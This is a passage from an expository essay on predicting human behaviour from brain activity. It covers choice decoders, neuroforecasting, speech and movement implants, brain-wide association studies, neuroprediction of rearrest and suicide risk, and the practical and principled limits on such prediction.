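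The decoder also did best for the people who were easiest to predict without it. In a harder version of the task, where the better option was rewarded only 75% of the time, Sang and colleagues compared volunteers' choices with those of a nearly ideal player. They trained a classifier to predict the ideal player's next choice from the volunteers' prefrontal activity. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 62.8% of the time for the half of the volunteers who played most like the ideal player, and 52.5% for the other half.

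A similar classifier identified the best action from the macaques' brain activity 86.3% of the time, against 62.7% with shuffled labels, although the monkeys often did something else. So their brains contained information about the better choice that did not always control what they did. People also act against what they know is best, for example by smoking when they are trying to quit, which folk psychology describes as weakness of will. Decoding what someone ought to do, given their goals, is therefore not enough to predict what they will do.

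Nearly all of these decoders work only for the people or species that supplied the training data. UT Austin's *Brain Scans Show We Take Risks Because We Can't Stop Ourselves*, an older fMRI study, generalised better. It looked for patterns across the whole brain that came before risky and safe choices in a video game, and used them to correctly predict the choices of people outside the training data 71% of the time. This is good evidence that different people's brains prepare for risk in similar ways, at least within one game.

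### A few brains and a large crowd

Neuroforecasting is the use of brain activity in a small group to predict what a much larger group will do. In 2012 Gregory Berns and Sara Moore reported scanning the brains of 27 teenagers while they listened to 120 little-known songs. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that responds to expected rewards, correlated weakly with each song's sales over the next three years, but the teenagers' own ratings did not.

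Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson found something similar in 2017 with crowdfunding, in which many people each pledge a little money online to fund a project. Thirty volunteers in a scanner decided which proposals to support. Activity in two brain regions predicted a volunteer's own choices, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens also forecast which projects would be funded weeks later. The volunteers' choices did not forecast this. In 2020 Lester Tong, Knutson and colleagues reported that brain activity during the first seconds of YouTube videos helped to forecast how often, and for how long, internet users would watch them.

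It seems odd that a brain region could forecast the public's choices better than the choices of the person it belongs to. Part of the explanation is averaging. Suppose a fraction s of the variation in one person's response to a set of films reflects something that the wider public shares, and the rest is private taste or noise in the scanner. If the public's response depends only on the shared part, the average response of n people correlates with it at

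$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{s}{s+(1-s)/n}}$$

With s = 0.04, one person's response correlates with the public's at only 0.2, but the average response of thirty people correlates at 0.75. By the conversion introduced for questionnaires, a forecast of whether a film will do better or worse than the median would be right 56% of the time from one scan and 77% from thirty. These numbers are invented, and a real market also depends on advertising and luck, but they show how a signal that is nearly useless from one person can be quite good when averaged over many.

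Averaging applies to volunteers' choices as well as their brain activity, so it does not explain why brain activity sometimes predicts the public's behaviour better. Knutson's explanation is that the early emotional response to an option is more widely shared than the choice itself. A volunteer may feel the same excitement about a film as everyone else but refuse to pay because rent is due. In that case, the excitement is a better guide to the public's response than the refusal.

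Genevsky, Tong and Knutson published a test of this idea in 2025, comparing samples that did and did not resemble the wider market. The participants' behaviour forecast the market well only when the sample resembled it, whereas forecasts from activity in the nucleus accumbens depended less on who was scanned. In the same year, Christin Scholz, Emily Falk and colleagues pooled sixteen imaging studies of persuasive messages, with more than 500 participants. Activity in regions involved in reward and in thinking about other people was related to how well a message worked, both on the person in the scanner and on larger audiences.

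Averaging brain data across people removes the individual circumstances needed to predict what one person will do, such as their rent. Averaging repeated scans of one person doesn't work for a first viewing of a film, which happens only once. Brain data also compare poorly with cheaper data. Vincent Etter and colleagues showed in 2013 that, four hours after a crowdfunding campaign's launch, early pledges and similar records could predict with 76% accuracy whether it would succeed. Brain data are more useful before a launch, when there are no pledges to count.

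Neuroforecasting shows that people's choices are not always the best guide to what others will do. But it forecasts how popular films and songs will be, and is very little help in predicting whether a particular person will buy a ticket.

### How a speech implant works

Decoders do far better when a person is trying to do something at that moment. The field's greatest success is the implant that turns attempted movement or speech into action for people with paralysis.

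For a speech implant, surgeons typically place electrodes in or on the motor areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. The participant sees a sentence on a screen and tries to say it, even if little intelligible sound comes out. Every few hundredths of a second, a computer records how active the neurons near each electrode are. Researchers label the recording with the sentence, written as phonemes, the roughly forty distinct sounds of English.

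Nobody knows exactly when the participant attempted each sound. The training program therefore adds up the probabilities a neural network assigns to every possible timing of the correct sequence of sounds, and adjusts the network to raise the total. After training on enough sentences, the network can estimate the probability of each sound at each moment of a new sentence.

A language model then turns sounds into words. For each candidate sentence W, the computer calculates a score such as

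$$\log P(W \mid \text{recording}) + \alpha \log P(W)$$

and chooses the sentence with the highest score. The first term measures how well the sounds fit the brain activity, the second how likely the sentence is in English, and α sets the weight of the second. If the sounds fit "water" and "daughter" equally well, then "a glass of" settles the matter. So part of the accuracy comes from what other people have written, with no help from the participant's brain.

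In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues decoded a woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute. Their system used a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 23.8% of words wrong. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues decoded speech more accurately in a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Their system, which recorded from 256 electrodes, reached 99.6% accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary after half an hour of training. With 125,000 words and another 1.4 hours of training, accuracy was 90.2%, and it later settled at 97.5%.

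By 2025 he was using the implant at home without researchers present, and he kept a full-time job. Card and colleagues reported more than 3,800 hours of use over nearly two years, at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary speech. Accuracy was above 99% when he tried to say words shown on a screen. In ordinary use, where only he knew what he meant to say, he marked 92% of sentences as at least mostly correct.

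Researchers have also tried to restore the voice itself. In 2025 Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues reported an implant that produced speech in 80-millisecond steps, at 47.5 words a minute from a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues gave Card's participant a synthetic voice with almost no delay, which let him change his intonation and sing simple tunes. Listeners who wrote down what they heard got a little over half the words right. The system had to produce each sound before the rest of the sentence was known and without a language model to correct it, which probably accounts for some of the gap between this accuracy and 99%.

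### Hands, fingers and the target

Movement decoders learn in much the same way. The participant watches a cursor or a virtual hand move and tries to make the same movement, while a program learns how each neuron's activity relates to the movement's speed and direction. In 2025 Matthew Willsey and colleagues reported that a man with paralysed limbs could separately control three groups of fingers on a virtual hand, reaching 76 targets a minute, and use them to fly a simulated drone. Justin Jude and colleagues decoded attempted typing on an ordinary keyboard layout at up to 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong.

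One method of improving such decoders relies on an explicit assumption about intention. When a cursor strays, its recorded path is a poor guide to what the user was trying to do. In work with monkeys published in 2012, Vikash Gilja and colleagues assumed that the monkey always wanted to move straight to the target and to stop once it got there. They changed the recorded movements to match this assumption and retrained the decoder on them, which greatly improved control. The corrected data were in effect a folk-psychological prediction of how a monkey that wants to reach a target would move.

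### Inner speech

Attempting to speak is tiring for people with paralysis, and imagining the words would be easier. In 2025 Erin Kunz, Willett and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of four people with paralysis and found that imagined speech produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. The researchers decoded imagined sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, getting up to 74% of the words right.

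The decoder picked up some thoughts that participants had not been asked to put into words, such as the numbers when they counted coloured shapes on a screen. But when the researchers asked open questions and let people think freely, the output was mostly gibberish. This matters for reading beliefs from the brain, because the implant decodes words that a person rehearses, and much of what a person believes at any moment is not in words.

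Kunz and colleagues also tried two safeguards. They trained one decoder of attempted speech to ignore inner speech, and they built another that stayed off until the user imagined an unusual password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. Cooperation also matters when decoding fMRI scans. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues trained an fMRI decoder to recover the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and people could defeat it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

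### An implant that moves first

An implant that decodes intentions could act on one before its owner is aware of it. Tyson Aflalo, Richard Andersen and colleagues tested this in 2022 with paralysed participants who had electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to plan movements. Participants freely chose whether and when to attempt a movement, and later reported when they had felt the urge. The neurons' activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported time of the urge, and a decoder using this activity could set off a movement before that time.

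The early rise in activity resembles Libet's result, but Aflalo and colleagues also found that it was part of a longer pattern that began when the participant first chose to do the task. They interpret the early activity as part of a plan the person had already adopted, with the urge coming at a later step in carrying it out. They could also adjust the decoder so that its movements matched the moment when participants felt they were choosing.

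The result depends on where the electrodes are. Jean-Paul Noel and colleagues (2025) recorded from the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, in a paralysed man whose implant moved his hand by stimulating his forearm. The neurons there became active at about the time he felt the intention to move. An engineer could therefore choose between a device that responds early and one whose actions its user recognises as intended. The second seems much better for a wheelchair near a staircase.

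### Scoring the decoders

Choice decoders and implants predict actions only moments ahead, whereas folk psychology often works days ahead. Starkweather's best predictions came within the last 600 milliseconds before a response. Implants have almost no lead time, because decoding begins when the person is already trying to speak. Forecasts made from brain scans months ahead are a different kind of prediction, with different problems.

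Implants provide much more detailed predictions than choice decoders do. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter once a reader knows the preceding text, or roughly five bits per word. A correctly decoded ten-word sentence therefore supplies about fifty bits that a good guesser could not have predicted from context. At 0.07 bit per choice, a decoder like Starkweather's would need about 700 choices to supply as much. Choice experiments could become more detailed. In the Pac-Man game in *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans*, a player collects dots in a corridor with a ghost at the far end and can turn back at any moment, so researchers could try to predict when the player will turn back as well as whether.

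A speech decoder can handle sentences it was never trained on, including ones nobody has said before. In this respect it resembles folk psychology. But it works for one person and needs new training for the next. The 71% decoder at UT Austin worked on people it wasn't trained on, though only for one kind of choice in one game.

The two kinds of work differ most in how much they add to what we could learn by asking. Starkweather's patients could have said which way they were leaning, and their answers might have been more accurate than 65.5%, though saying it aloud might also have changed their minds. For a man with ALS, the decoder makes asking possible. It lets him communicate far more than his unaided speech does, but no more than an able-bodied person can by speaking. Apart from slips like the counting, it tells people only what he means to say.

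### Whose labels?

Every decoder here learned from labels that someone wrote in the language of folk psychology. Gill's patients chose "money now" or "money later", and these labels describe what they wanted, since nothing in the button press itself makes it a choice for later. In the speech implants, the label was the sentence the participant was trying to say. A paralysed person makes no movement that could be used instead, so the intention is the only label available. If the participant had been thinking about something else while the sentence was on the screen, the label would have been wrong, and the researchers would have had to consider what he was thinking to see why.

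The implant results give reductionists some support. On David Lewis's account, an intention is whatever state fills the role of an intention. The state the implant detects fills much of that role: it arises when a person decides to say "water", differs from the state for "coffee", and produces the word "water" once a machine replaces the damaged nerves. It would be surprising if the implant could reach 99% accuracy on thousands of sentences when the category "intention" picked out nothing.

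The result is better evidence for intentions than for beliefs, though. The electrodes sit in motor areas, and the decoder mainly recovers a plan for moving the lips and tongue. It would produce the same output for a participant who tried to say a sentence he thought false as for one who believed it. Bermúdez could reasonably say that these movement plans are the fine-grained representations he has in mind, and that nobody has decoded why the man wants water.

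Eliminativists can also reply that a decoder trained on folk labels might in time replace them. The first people to make thermometers had to check them against what felt hot and cold, but physicists later used thermometers to correct those judgments. For example, a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room, although both are the same temperature.

To replace folk psychology, a decoder would have to find its own categories and predict better with them. Researchers could test this by training one model on recordings sorted by what people say they intend and another on the same recordings unsorted, then comparing how well each predicts what people do next. If the second model predicted much better and its categories did not correspond to intentions, eliminativists would have early evidence that brain recordings could replace talk of intentions. If the participants were paralysed,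 researchers would still need to know what they were trying to do to make the comparison.

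## Predicting a person's later conduct from a brain scan

Someone who knows that a man is careless with money can roughly predict how he will behave next year. Choice decoders and implants can't do this because they work only moments ahead. To forecast conduct months ahead, neuroscientists need to find lasting differences between people's brains that correlate with differences in their behavior.

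In brain-wide association studies, researchers scan many people, give each of them tests or questionnaires, and calculate how strongly each brain measurement correlates with each score. Two common measurements are the thickness of the cortex and functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. Researchers usually measure functional connectivity while the person rests in the scanner.

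### Weak links and small samples

The typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants, and small studies have often reported correlations above 0.2 between a brain measurement and a score. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, checked such links in three datasets totalling about 50,000 people. In their main analysis, of nearly 4,000 American children aged nine and ten, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that held up in a separate group of children was 0.16.

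Even a correlation of 0.2 is weak. It means the brain measurement accounts for 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in the score. By the conversion used earlier for questionnaires, someone relying on the measurement would correctly predict whether a person scores above or below the median 56% of the time.

Weak links are hard to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of r at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a study needs about

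$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{r^2} \approx \frac{7.85}{r^2}$$

people. A result has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 ensures that it does so four times out of five. For r = 0.2 the formula gives about 200 people. For 0.06 it gives about 2,200, which matches Marek and colleagues' own estimate, and for 0.01 nearly 80,000.

Small studies also tend to produce exaggerated correlations. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant. If the true value is 0.06, the study will either find no significant link or report one more than six times too strong. Journals prefer significant results, so readers mostly see the exaggerated ones. A stricter significance threshold makes this worse, because a correlation has to be even larger to pass it. When Marek and colleagues compared two groups of nearly 2,000 children each, only 25%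 of the links that were significant in one group were also significant in the other. With fewer than 500 children in each group, the figure was around 5%.

Small samples can even reverse the apparent direction of a link. Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, studied body mass index and grey matter density in 3,401 people. At the point in the brain where the link was strongest, the correlation was −0.19, which explains 3.6% of the variation. In random samples of 25 people from the same data, the link seemed to explain 9.1% of the variation on average, and the correlation ranged from −0.73 to +0.60.

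### How far better methods help

Researchers can get stronger predictions by combining thousands of brain measurements in one model. In the best of Marek and colleagues' combined models, predicted scores for acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, had a correlation of 0.39 with actual scores. That model explained 15% of the variation in scores, which is enough to place about 63% of people correctly above or below the median. Across all such models, the correlation averaged 0.17 in new people, compared with 0.46 in the people whose data were used to build the models.

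Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that proper out-of-sample testing removes the exaggeration. Using high-quality scans of about 1,000 young adults, they found that 75 to 500 people were enough for replicable results on five of six measures. The predictions correlated with the actual values at about 0.2 on average.

Marek's group then ran the same code on the larger and more varied sample of children. In *Reply to*, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) report that 31% of 64 links replicated when they trained the model on 1,000 children, 14% with 500 and none with 75. They also point out that one of Spisak and colleagues' six measures was age, which is not really a behaviour.

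The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Strong links between brain and behavior replicate in small samples, and weak links, which don't, hardly matter for predicting individuals. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* (2025) reports that links needing more than 400 people to replicate explained less than 2% of the variation, and argues that models built on them have little practical use.

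Another remedy is to recruit more people with very high or very low scores. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) showed that this strengthens the measured effect by a median factor of 1.4. It makes a link easier to detect but does not change how brains and behaviour are related in the population. Kang and colleagues did not measure how accurately anyone could predict an individual's behaviour, and most people do not have extreme scores.

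Longer scans do improve predictions. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, started with 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each, whose data predicted a general score for cognitive ability in new people with a correlation of 0.33. Scanning the same number of people for 58 minutes raised this to 0.40, and scanning 700 people for 14 minutes raised it to 0.45. A longer scan measures each brain more accurately, but only more people can improve the rule that connects the measurement to the score. Ooi and colleagues recommend scans of at least 30 minutes, which on average cost 22% less than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy. (Their abstract also gives a figure of 0.89, which describes how well a formula predicts the accuracy of a study, not how well a scan predicts a person.)

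Cognitive ability was the easiest thing to predict. In the same dataset of young adults, only 29 of 59 measures ever reached a correlation above 0.1. Bigger AI models have not solved the problem so far. Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026), in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, tested three large models pretrained on fMRI recordings. All three predicted cognition worse than a simple linear regression on functional connectivity, and the larger version of one model did worse than its smaller version.

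Giving a child cognitive tests is also much cheaper than predicting the scores from a brain scan, which costs around $1,000 an hour. Scores on the test battery that Marek and colleagues used correlate at about 0.90 when people take it twice. A scan would be more useful for predicting something that no test measures directly, such as whether a person will commit a crime or fall ill again.

### Who will be arrested again

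Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues (2013, *Neuroprediction of future rearrest*) scanned 96 men shortly before they left two prisons in New Mexico. The men had to press a button when they saw an X but not when they saw a K. The X came up 84% of the time, so pressing became a habit, and the men wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the Ks. The researchers measured how strongly each man's anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline that responds to errors, reacted to these mistakes. They then followed the men's arrest records for up to four years.

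Men with low activity in this region had about twice the odds of rearrest, even after the researchers allowed for age, psychopathy scores, alcohol and drug use, and errors on the task. Activity in a comparison region further forward did not predict rearrest.

The scans would have improved predictions only slightly. Police rearrested 60% of the men in the low-activity half and 46% of those in the high-activity half. Predicting rearrest only for the low-activity half would have been right for about 57% of the men, compared with about 53% for predicting that all of them would be rearrested.

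Even 57% is probably too high, because it was calculated from the same men whose data revealed the link. Aharoni and colleagues published their data, so Russell Poldrack could test the model on men whose data had not been used to fit it. His *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?* (2013) scores the forecasts by the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Giving every man the same forecast scored 0.214, adding the brain measurement improved this to 0.207, and adding age as well improved it to 0.203. Poldrack concluded that the scan carries information about rearrest but adds very little, and that other facts about the men might have done as well.

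Members of the same team later tested the region in 248 women. *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women* (Allen, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) reports that activity there again predicted rearrest for non-violent felonies, but in the opposite direction, with higher activity linked to rearrest. Error signals may work differently in women and men, or one of the findings may be partly due to chance. Either way, applying the men's rule to these women would have flagged those less likely to be rearrested.

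Other results also suggest a modest gain. *Age of gray matters* describes a program trained to estimate age from brain scans of 1,332 incarcerated men. In 93 other offenders, the apparent age of certain parts of the brain predicted reoffending better than the men's actual ages did, and the best predictions combined scans with psychological and behavioural measures. According to *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026), existing risk tools, which rely mainly on behaviour, are 65–75% accurate. It cites a study in which a model based mainly on prior convictions, cannabis use and aggression was 68–75% accurate, and adding biological measures raised this to 72–80%.

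### The retracted suicide study

In a 2017 study, Marcel Just and colleagues scanned 17 young people who had thoughts of suicide and 17 who did not, while each thought about 30 words, such as "death", "cruelty" and "carefree", for three seconds per word. *Machine learning as the new approach to understand biomarkers of suicidal behavior* reports that a classifier using six of the words and five brain regions told the two groups apart with 91% accuracy.

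Just and colleagues retracted the paper in 2023, after Timothy Verstynen and Konrad Kording pointed out that the team had chosen the words and brain regions that best separated the participants, then measured accuracy on those same people. Guessing would get 31 of 34 people right only about once in 2.6 million attempts. But there are 593,775 ways to choose six words from thirty, and choosing regions as well multiplies the possibilities. Even a partial search of these combinations can find one that fits 34 people by luck.

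Even a sound version of the study would have added little to asking people directly. The researchers knew which volunteers had suicidal thoughts because the volunteers had told them. The scan would be useful for people who hide such thoughts, but the study did not test them. Ordinary questions also identify people at risk fairly well. *Prediction of suicidal ideation and attempt in 9 and 10 year-old children* used answers about loneliness, worthlessness, impulsivity and similar risks from a study of more than 11,000 children. Given one child with suicidal thoughts and one without, its models ranked the first as more at risk 70% of the time.

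### Relapse and treatment

The case for scans looks better in depression, where one experiment suggests that they add information the medical history lacks. *How developmental neuroscience can help address the problem of child poverty* summarises the experiment, which studied patients who had recovered. Their number of past episodes, the severity of their symptoms and the time since recovery did not by themselves predict who would stay well for 14 months. But fMRI recordings made while the patients thought about blaming themselves or other people predicted it with 75% accuracy.

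One such result is not enough to guide treatment. In 2024 Adam Chekroud and colleagues tested models that used clinical records, rather than scans, to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to medication. The models predicted well within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance in other trials. A scan-based forecast also needs to work in new hospitals. The 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients stayed well, since a doctor who predicted that every patient would stay well might be right as often.

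### What a positive result means

Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and 20% of them, or 200, will reoffend. A test correctly flags 75% of those who will (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 75% of those who won't (its specificity). It flags 150 of the 200 future offenders, but also 200 of the 800 others. Of the 350 people it flags, only 150 reoffend, which is 43%. In general, if b is the share of people who will reoffend, the share of flagged people who do is

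$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times b}{\text{sensitivity}\times b+(1-\text{specificity})(1-b)}$$

The test is correct for 75% of the 1,000 people, while predicting that nobody will reoffend would be correct for 80%. The test is still informative because the people it flags are more than twice as likely to reoffend as the average person in the group, and only 8% of the people it clears reoffend.

How often the same test's warnings are correct depends on how common the predicted outcome is. Among Aharoni's men, about 53% of whom police rearrested, roughly 77% of its warnings would be correct. If it predicted suicide attempts in a population where one person in 200 makes an attempt each year, fewer than 2% would be. Even with 91% sensitivity and specificity, which would make it as accurate as Just and colleagues claimed their test to be, only about 5% of its warnings would be correct in that population.

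### From the group to one person

Aharoni and colleagues wrote that even if other researchers replicated their result, it would not show whether brain scans are suitable for predictions about individuals. They also doubted that brain markers used on their own would ever outperform existing risk tools.

Researchers can be confident that low-activity men reoffend more often than other men and still be unsure whether a particular low-activity man will reoffend. A study of a million men could establish the two rates, 60% for low-activity men and 46% for the others, almost exactly. The forecast for each man would still be 60% or 46%, because a larger sample reduces the error in a group's average but not the differences between its members.

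Learning that a man was in the low-activity half raised his estimated odds of rearrest from 53:47 to 60:40, a factor of about 1.33. If that factor held in a population where 20% reoffend, low activity would raise a man's estimated risk from 20% to roughly 25%, and high activity would lower it to roughly 16%.

A man also belongs to many groups at once. He may have low activity in his anterior cingulate, be 45 years old, have one conviction and have just found a job, and each of these groups reoffends at a different rate. A parole officer who knows him can weigh facts that no dataset records, such as that he has stopped seeing the friends he used to steal with. She may weigh them badly, and surveys of people's circumstances also have a poor record of predicting particular events. But a scan still has to improve on the predictions she can make without it.

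A link found by comparing people may also fail to hold within one person over time. Kang and colleagues found that children with more grey matter tended to score differently on cognitive tests from children with less, but a child's scores did not change along with their own grey matter. Likewise, even a reliable link between low cingulate activity and rearrest would not show that a man becomes less likely to reoffend when his activity rises. Aharoni and colleagues suggest testing that possibility in trials of therapies that train self-control. In the meantime, they think brain measurements may help researchers learn which groups of offenders respond to which treatments.

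## Which limits on prediction are practical and which hold in principle

Brain scans add so little to forecasts of rearrest partly because scanners are crude. That limit is practical, because better instruments, more data or faster computers could remove it. A limit holds in principle if it would remain even with a perfect scanner and unlimited computing power. Eliminativists can accept practical limits because they rely on a future, mature neuroscience, but a limit in principle would apply to that neuroscience too.

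Human action is hard to predict because researchers can measure and model only a little of the brain, small errors grow in a noisy system, and people can defy a prediction when they hear it.

### Recording more neurons

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Probes in the brains of mice can record one or two thousand at once. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated that the number researchers could record simultaneously had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 2,000 to 86 billion would take about 25 doublings, or nearly 180 years.

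A forecaster may not need every neuron, though. In 2024 Jason Manley, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues used a microscope to record up to a million neurons in the mouse cortex. About half of the variation in activity fell into sixteen patterns related to what the mouse was doing. The more neurons they included, the more patterns they found that had no visible connection to behaviour. A modest sample of neurons could be enough if those extra patterns don't matter for action, but not if some of them carry memories or plans that affect the mouse's behaviour an hour later.

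In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of research groups, published recordings from 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice. The mice turned a small wheel to move a striped patch to the middle of a screen. Signals related to the movement and the reward appeared almost everywhere, which fits the finding of Khilkevich and colleagues that evidence builds up across most of the brain. So researchers can't expect to predict choices by finding one decision area, but they can expect to learn something from electrodes in many places. However, the total combines hundreds of separate sessions, each of which recorded only a tiny part of one mouse's brain.

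### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Another approach is to map the connections between neurons and calculate what the network will do. Biologists published a nearly complete map for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can use it to reliably predict what a worm will do next. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no direct connection with.

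Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly, whose brain has about 139,000 neurons and tens of millions of connections. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of this brain in which every neuron followed the same simple rule and differed only in its wiring. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond in real flies and some that flies need to start feeding.

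A hungry fly and a well-fed one can have much the same wiring. A wiring map shows which neurons can influence which, but to predict what a fly will do at three o'clock, a researcher would also need to know the current activity of its neurons and the levels of its hormones. Researchers make these maps by cutting a dead brain into extremely thin slices and photographing them, so a map of a person's brain would come too late to predict what that person does. A map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1,400 terabytes, and a whole brain is about a million times larger.

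These limits are all practical, but removing one can reveal another. In the worm, for example, a complete map did not provide the chemical signals or the activity.

### Forecasting the neurons themselves

A recent alternative is to train a model on recordings alone, without the wiring. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Behavioral Decoding from Next-Step Spike Forecasts at Population Scale*, trained a model on recordings of up to 1,998 mouse neurons. From half a second of activity, it forecast how much each neuron would fire in the next 50 milliseconds. Its training included no information about what the mice did.

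In one set of experiments, mice could turn a wheel left, turn it right or hold it still. A simple classifier that used only the model's forecasts identified which of the three a mouse did in 75.7% of trials, compared with 33% for guessing. Classifiers that used the recorded activity directly were right in 70% to 72%. So learning to forecast neurons also made information about behaviour easier to decode. A second dataset showed no such improvement, with both methods identifying about 85% of choices. The classifier also combined evidence from throughout the active part of each trial, so it probably recognised many choices that were already under way.

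The forecasts for individual neurons were poor, with an average correlation of 0.18 with actual firing, but the correlation for the total activity of all the recorded neurons was 0.78. The random part of each neuron's firing largely cancels out when many neurons are added together. A neuroscience that predicts action will therefore probably work with quantities that describe large groups of cells. This fits the view of reductionists, who expect beliefs and intentions to be quantities of roughly that sort.

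Fifty milliseconds is a very short horizon. To predict further ahead, the model would have to use its own forecasts as input in place of recordings, and its errors would compound.

### How fast errors grow

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike from a neuron in a rat's cortex leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. In a simulation of a million neurons that Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman published in 2008, adding one spike changed the pattern of activity across the whole model cortex within half a second.

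Scientists call a system chaotic if small differences in its state grow exponentially like this. Suppose a forecaster measures the brain's state with an error δ, and the error grows at a rate λ, so that after a time t it is δ multiplied by e to the power λt. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, it lasts for

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

If λ is 10 per second, an error nearly triples every tenth of a second. If the initial error is also a hundredth of the largest tolerable one, the forecast lasts 0.46 seconds, because the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. A scanner a thousand times more precise would raise the logarithm to 11.5 and extend the forecast to 1.15 seconds. That is a gain of 6.9/λ, or 0.69 seconds, and the next thousandfold improvement would add only the same amount. To forecast a whole day ahead, the initial error would have to be smaller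 than the tolerable one by a factor of 1 followed by about 375,000 zeros.

The limit that chaos sets on prediction is hard to classify as practical or in principle. Predicting another fraction of a second ahead is a practical problem of measuring the initial state more precisely, and if physics were deterministic, there would be no final limit on how far ahead we could predict. But on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, the measurement error δ has a smallest possible value. If so, no instrument could let us predict a truly chaotic process in the brain beyond a certain time.

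Nobody knows λ for a human brain. Researchers tried to estimate it from EEG recordings in the 1980s and 1990s, but ordinary noise can produce similar estimates. There is also no reason to expect errors to grow at the same rate in everything a forecaster might want to predict. The exact timing of spikes may be unpredictable after a second, while a man's dislike of getting wet can last for decades. Similarly, meteorologists can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next June, but they know that June will be warmer than January.

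Brains must also damp many disturbances, or people couldn't sign their names consistently. So chaos should matter most for arbitrary choices that noise can settle, like those of Libet's students, and much less for planned actions, like taking Friday's train after buying a ticket.

### Choices that look random

When a model fails to predict a choice, the choice may be random or the model may be missing something. *How the Brain ‘Plays’ With Predictability and Randomness* (Neuroscience News) reports that in rodents, one frontal area carried the predictable part of when an animal would act, and another carried the part that varied apparently at random. Timing that looked random to someone who knew only the animal's situation was therefore partly visible in its brain activity, which is a reason to be careful about calling an unpredicted choice random.

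In *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), Luo, Xiong and colleagues looked for hidden patterns in the choices of 1,392 people who played two slot machines. Each game began with four fixed turns, after which participants chose freely, once in short games and six times in long ones. Trying the machine that looks worse makes more sense in a long game, because there is time to use what one learns. People's first free choices were more variable in the long games, and psychologists' standard formula treats the extra variation as noise.

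Luo and colleagues trained seven kinds of neural network on the same choices. The networks fitted the choices clearly better than the formula did, so some of what had seemed to be noise was predictable. But even when the networks were given each player's identity, they correctly predicted the first free choice only about 82% of the time in short games and 76% in long ones. The gap between short and long games was present in people's first game. Within long games, choices became easier to predict as fewer turns remained.

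The study's title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion. Luo and colleagues point out that they did not record where people looked, how they fidgeted, or how alert or bored they were, and any of these might account for the remaining variation. Their check on the influence of earlier games was also rather weak, because the networks could carry over information only from the fixed turns of those games, not from the person's free choices. Given this result, more flexible models of the same behavioural data probably won't close the gap, but a brain recording still might.

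People who try to be unpredictable are often bad at it. *Random is as random does* (Harford, 2026) describes a machine that Claude Shannon built at Bell Labs in the 1950s to guess whether a person would choose a left or a right lever. It was right 65% of the time, about as often as Starkweather's model, which used electrodes inside the skull to predict risky choices in a different task.

Even mice can learn to be unpredictable with practice and an incentive. In *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games*, Aloor, Sit and colleagues had mice play against an opponent that exploited any pattern in their choices and rewards. The mice began with predictable habits but came to choose almost as randomly as an optimal player would. Monkeys playing the same game used a similar strategy. While the mice were still following rewards, the strength of the reward signal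 in the cortex predicted their next choice. Once they played randomly, the signal remained but no longer predicted their choices. A decoder like that of Sang and colleagues, which bases its predictions on the brain's response to the last outcome, would presumably fail to predict such a mouse's next choice.

A recording might still show which strategy the animal is using. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Keeping your opponent guessing* reports that the brain chemical norepinephrine carried slower information that shaped the mice's broader strategy.

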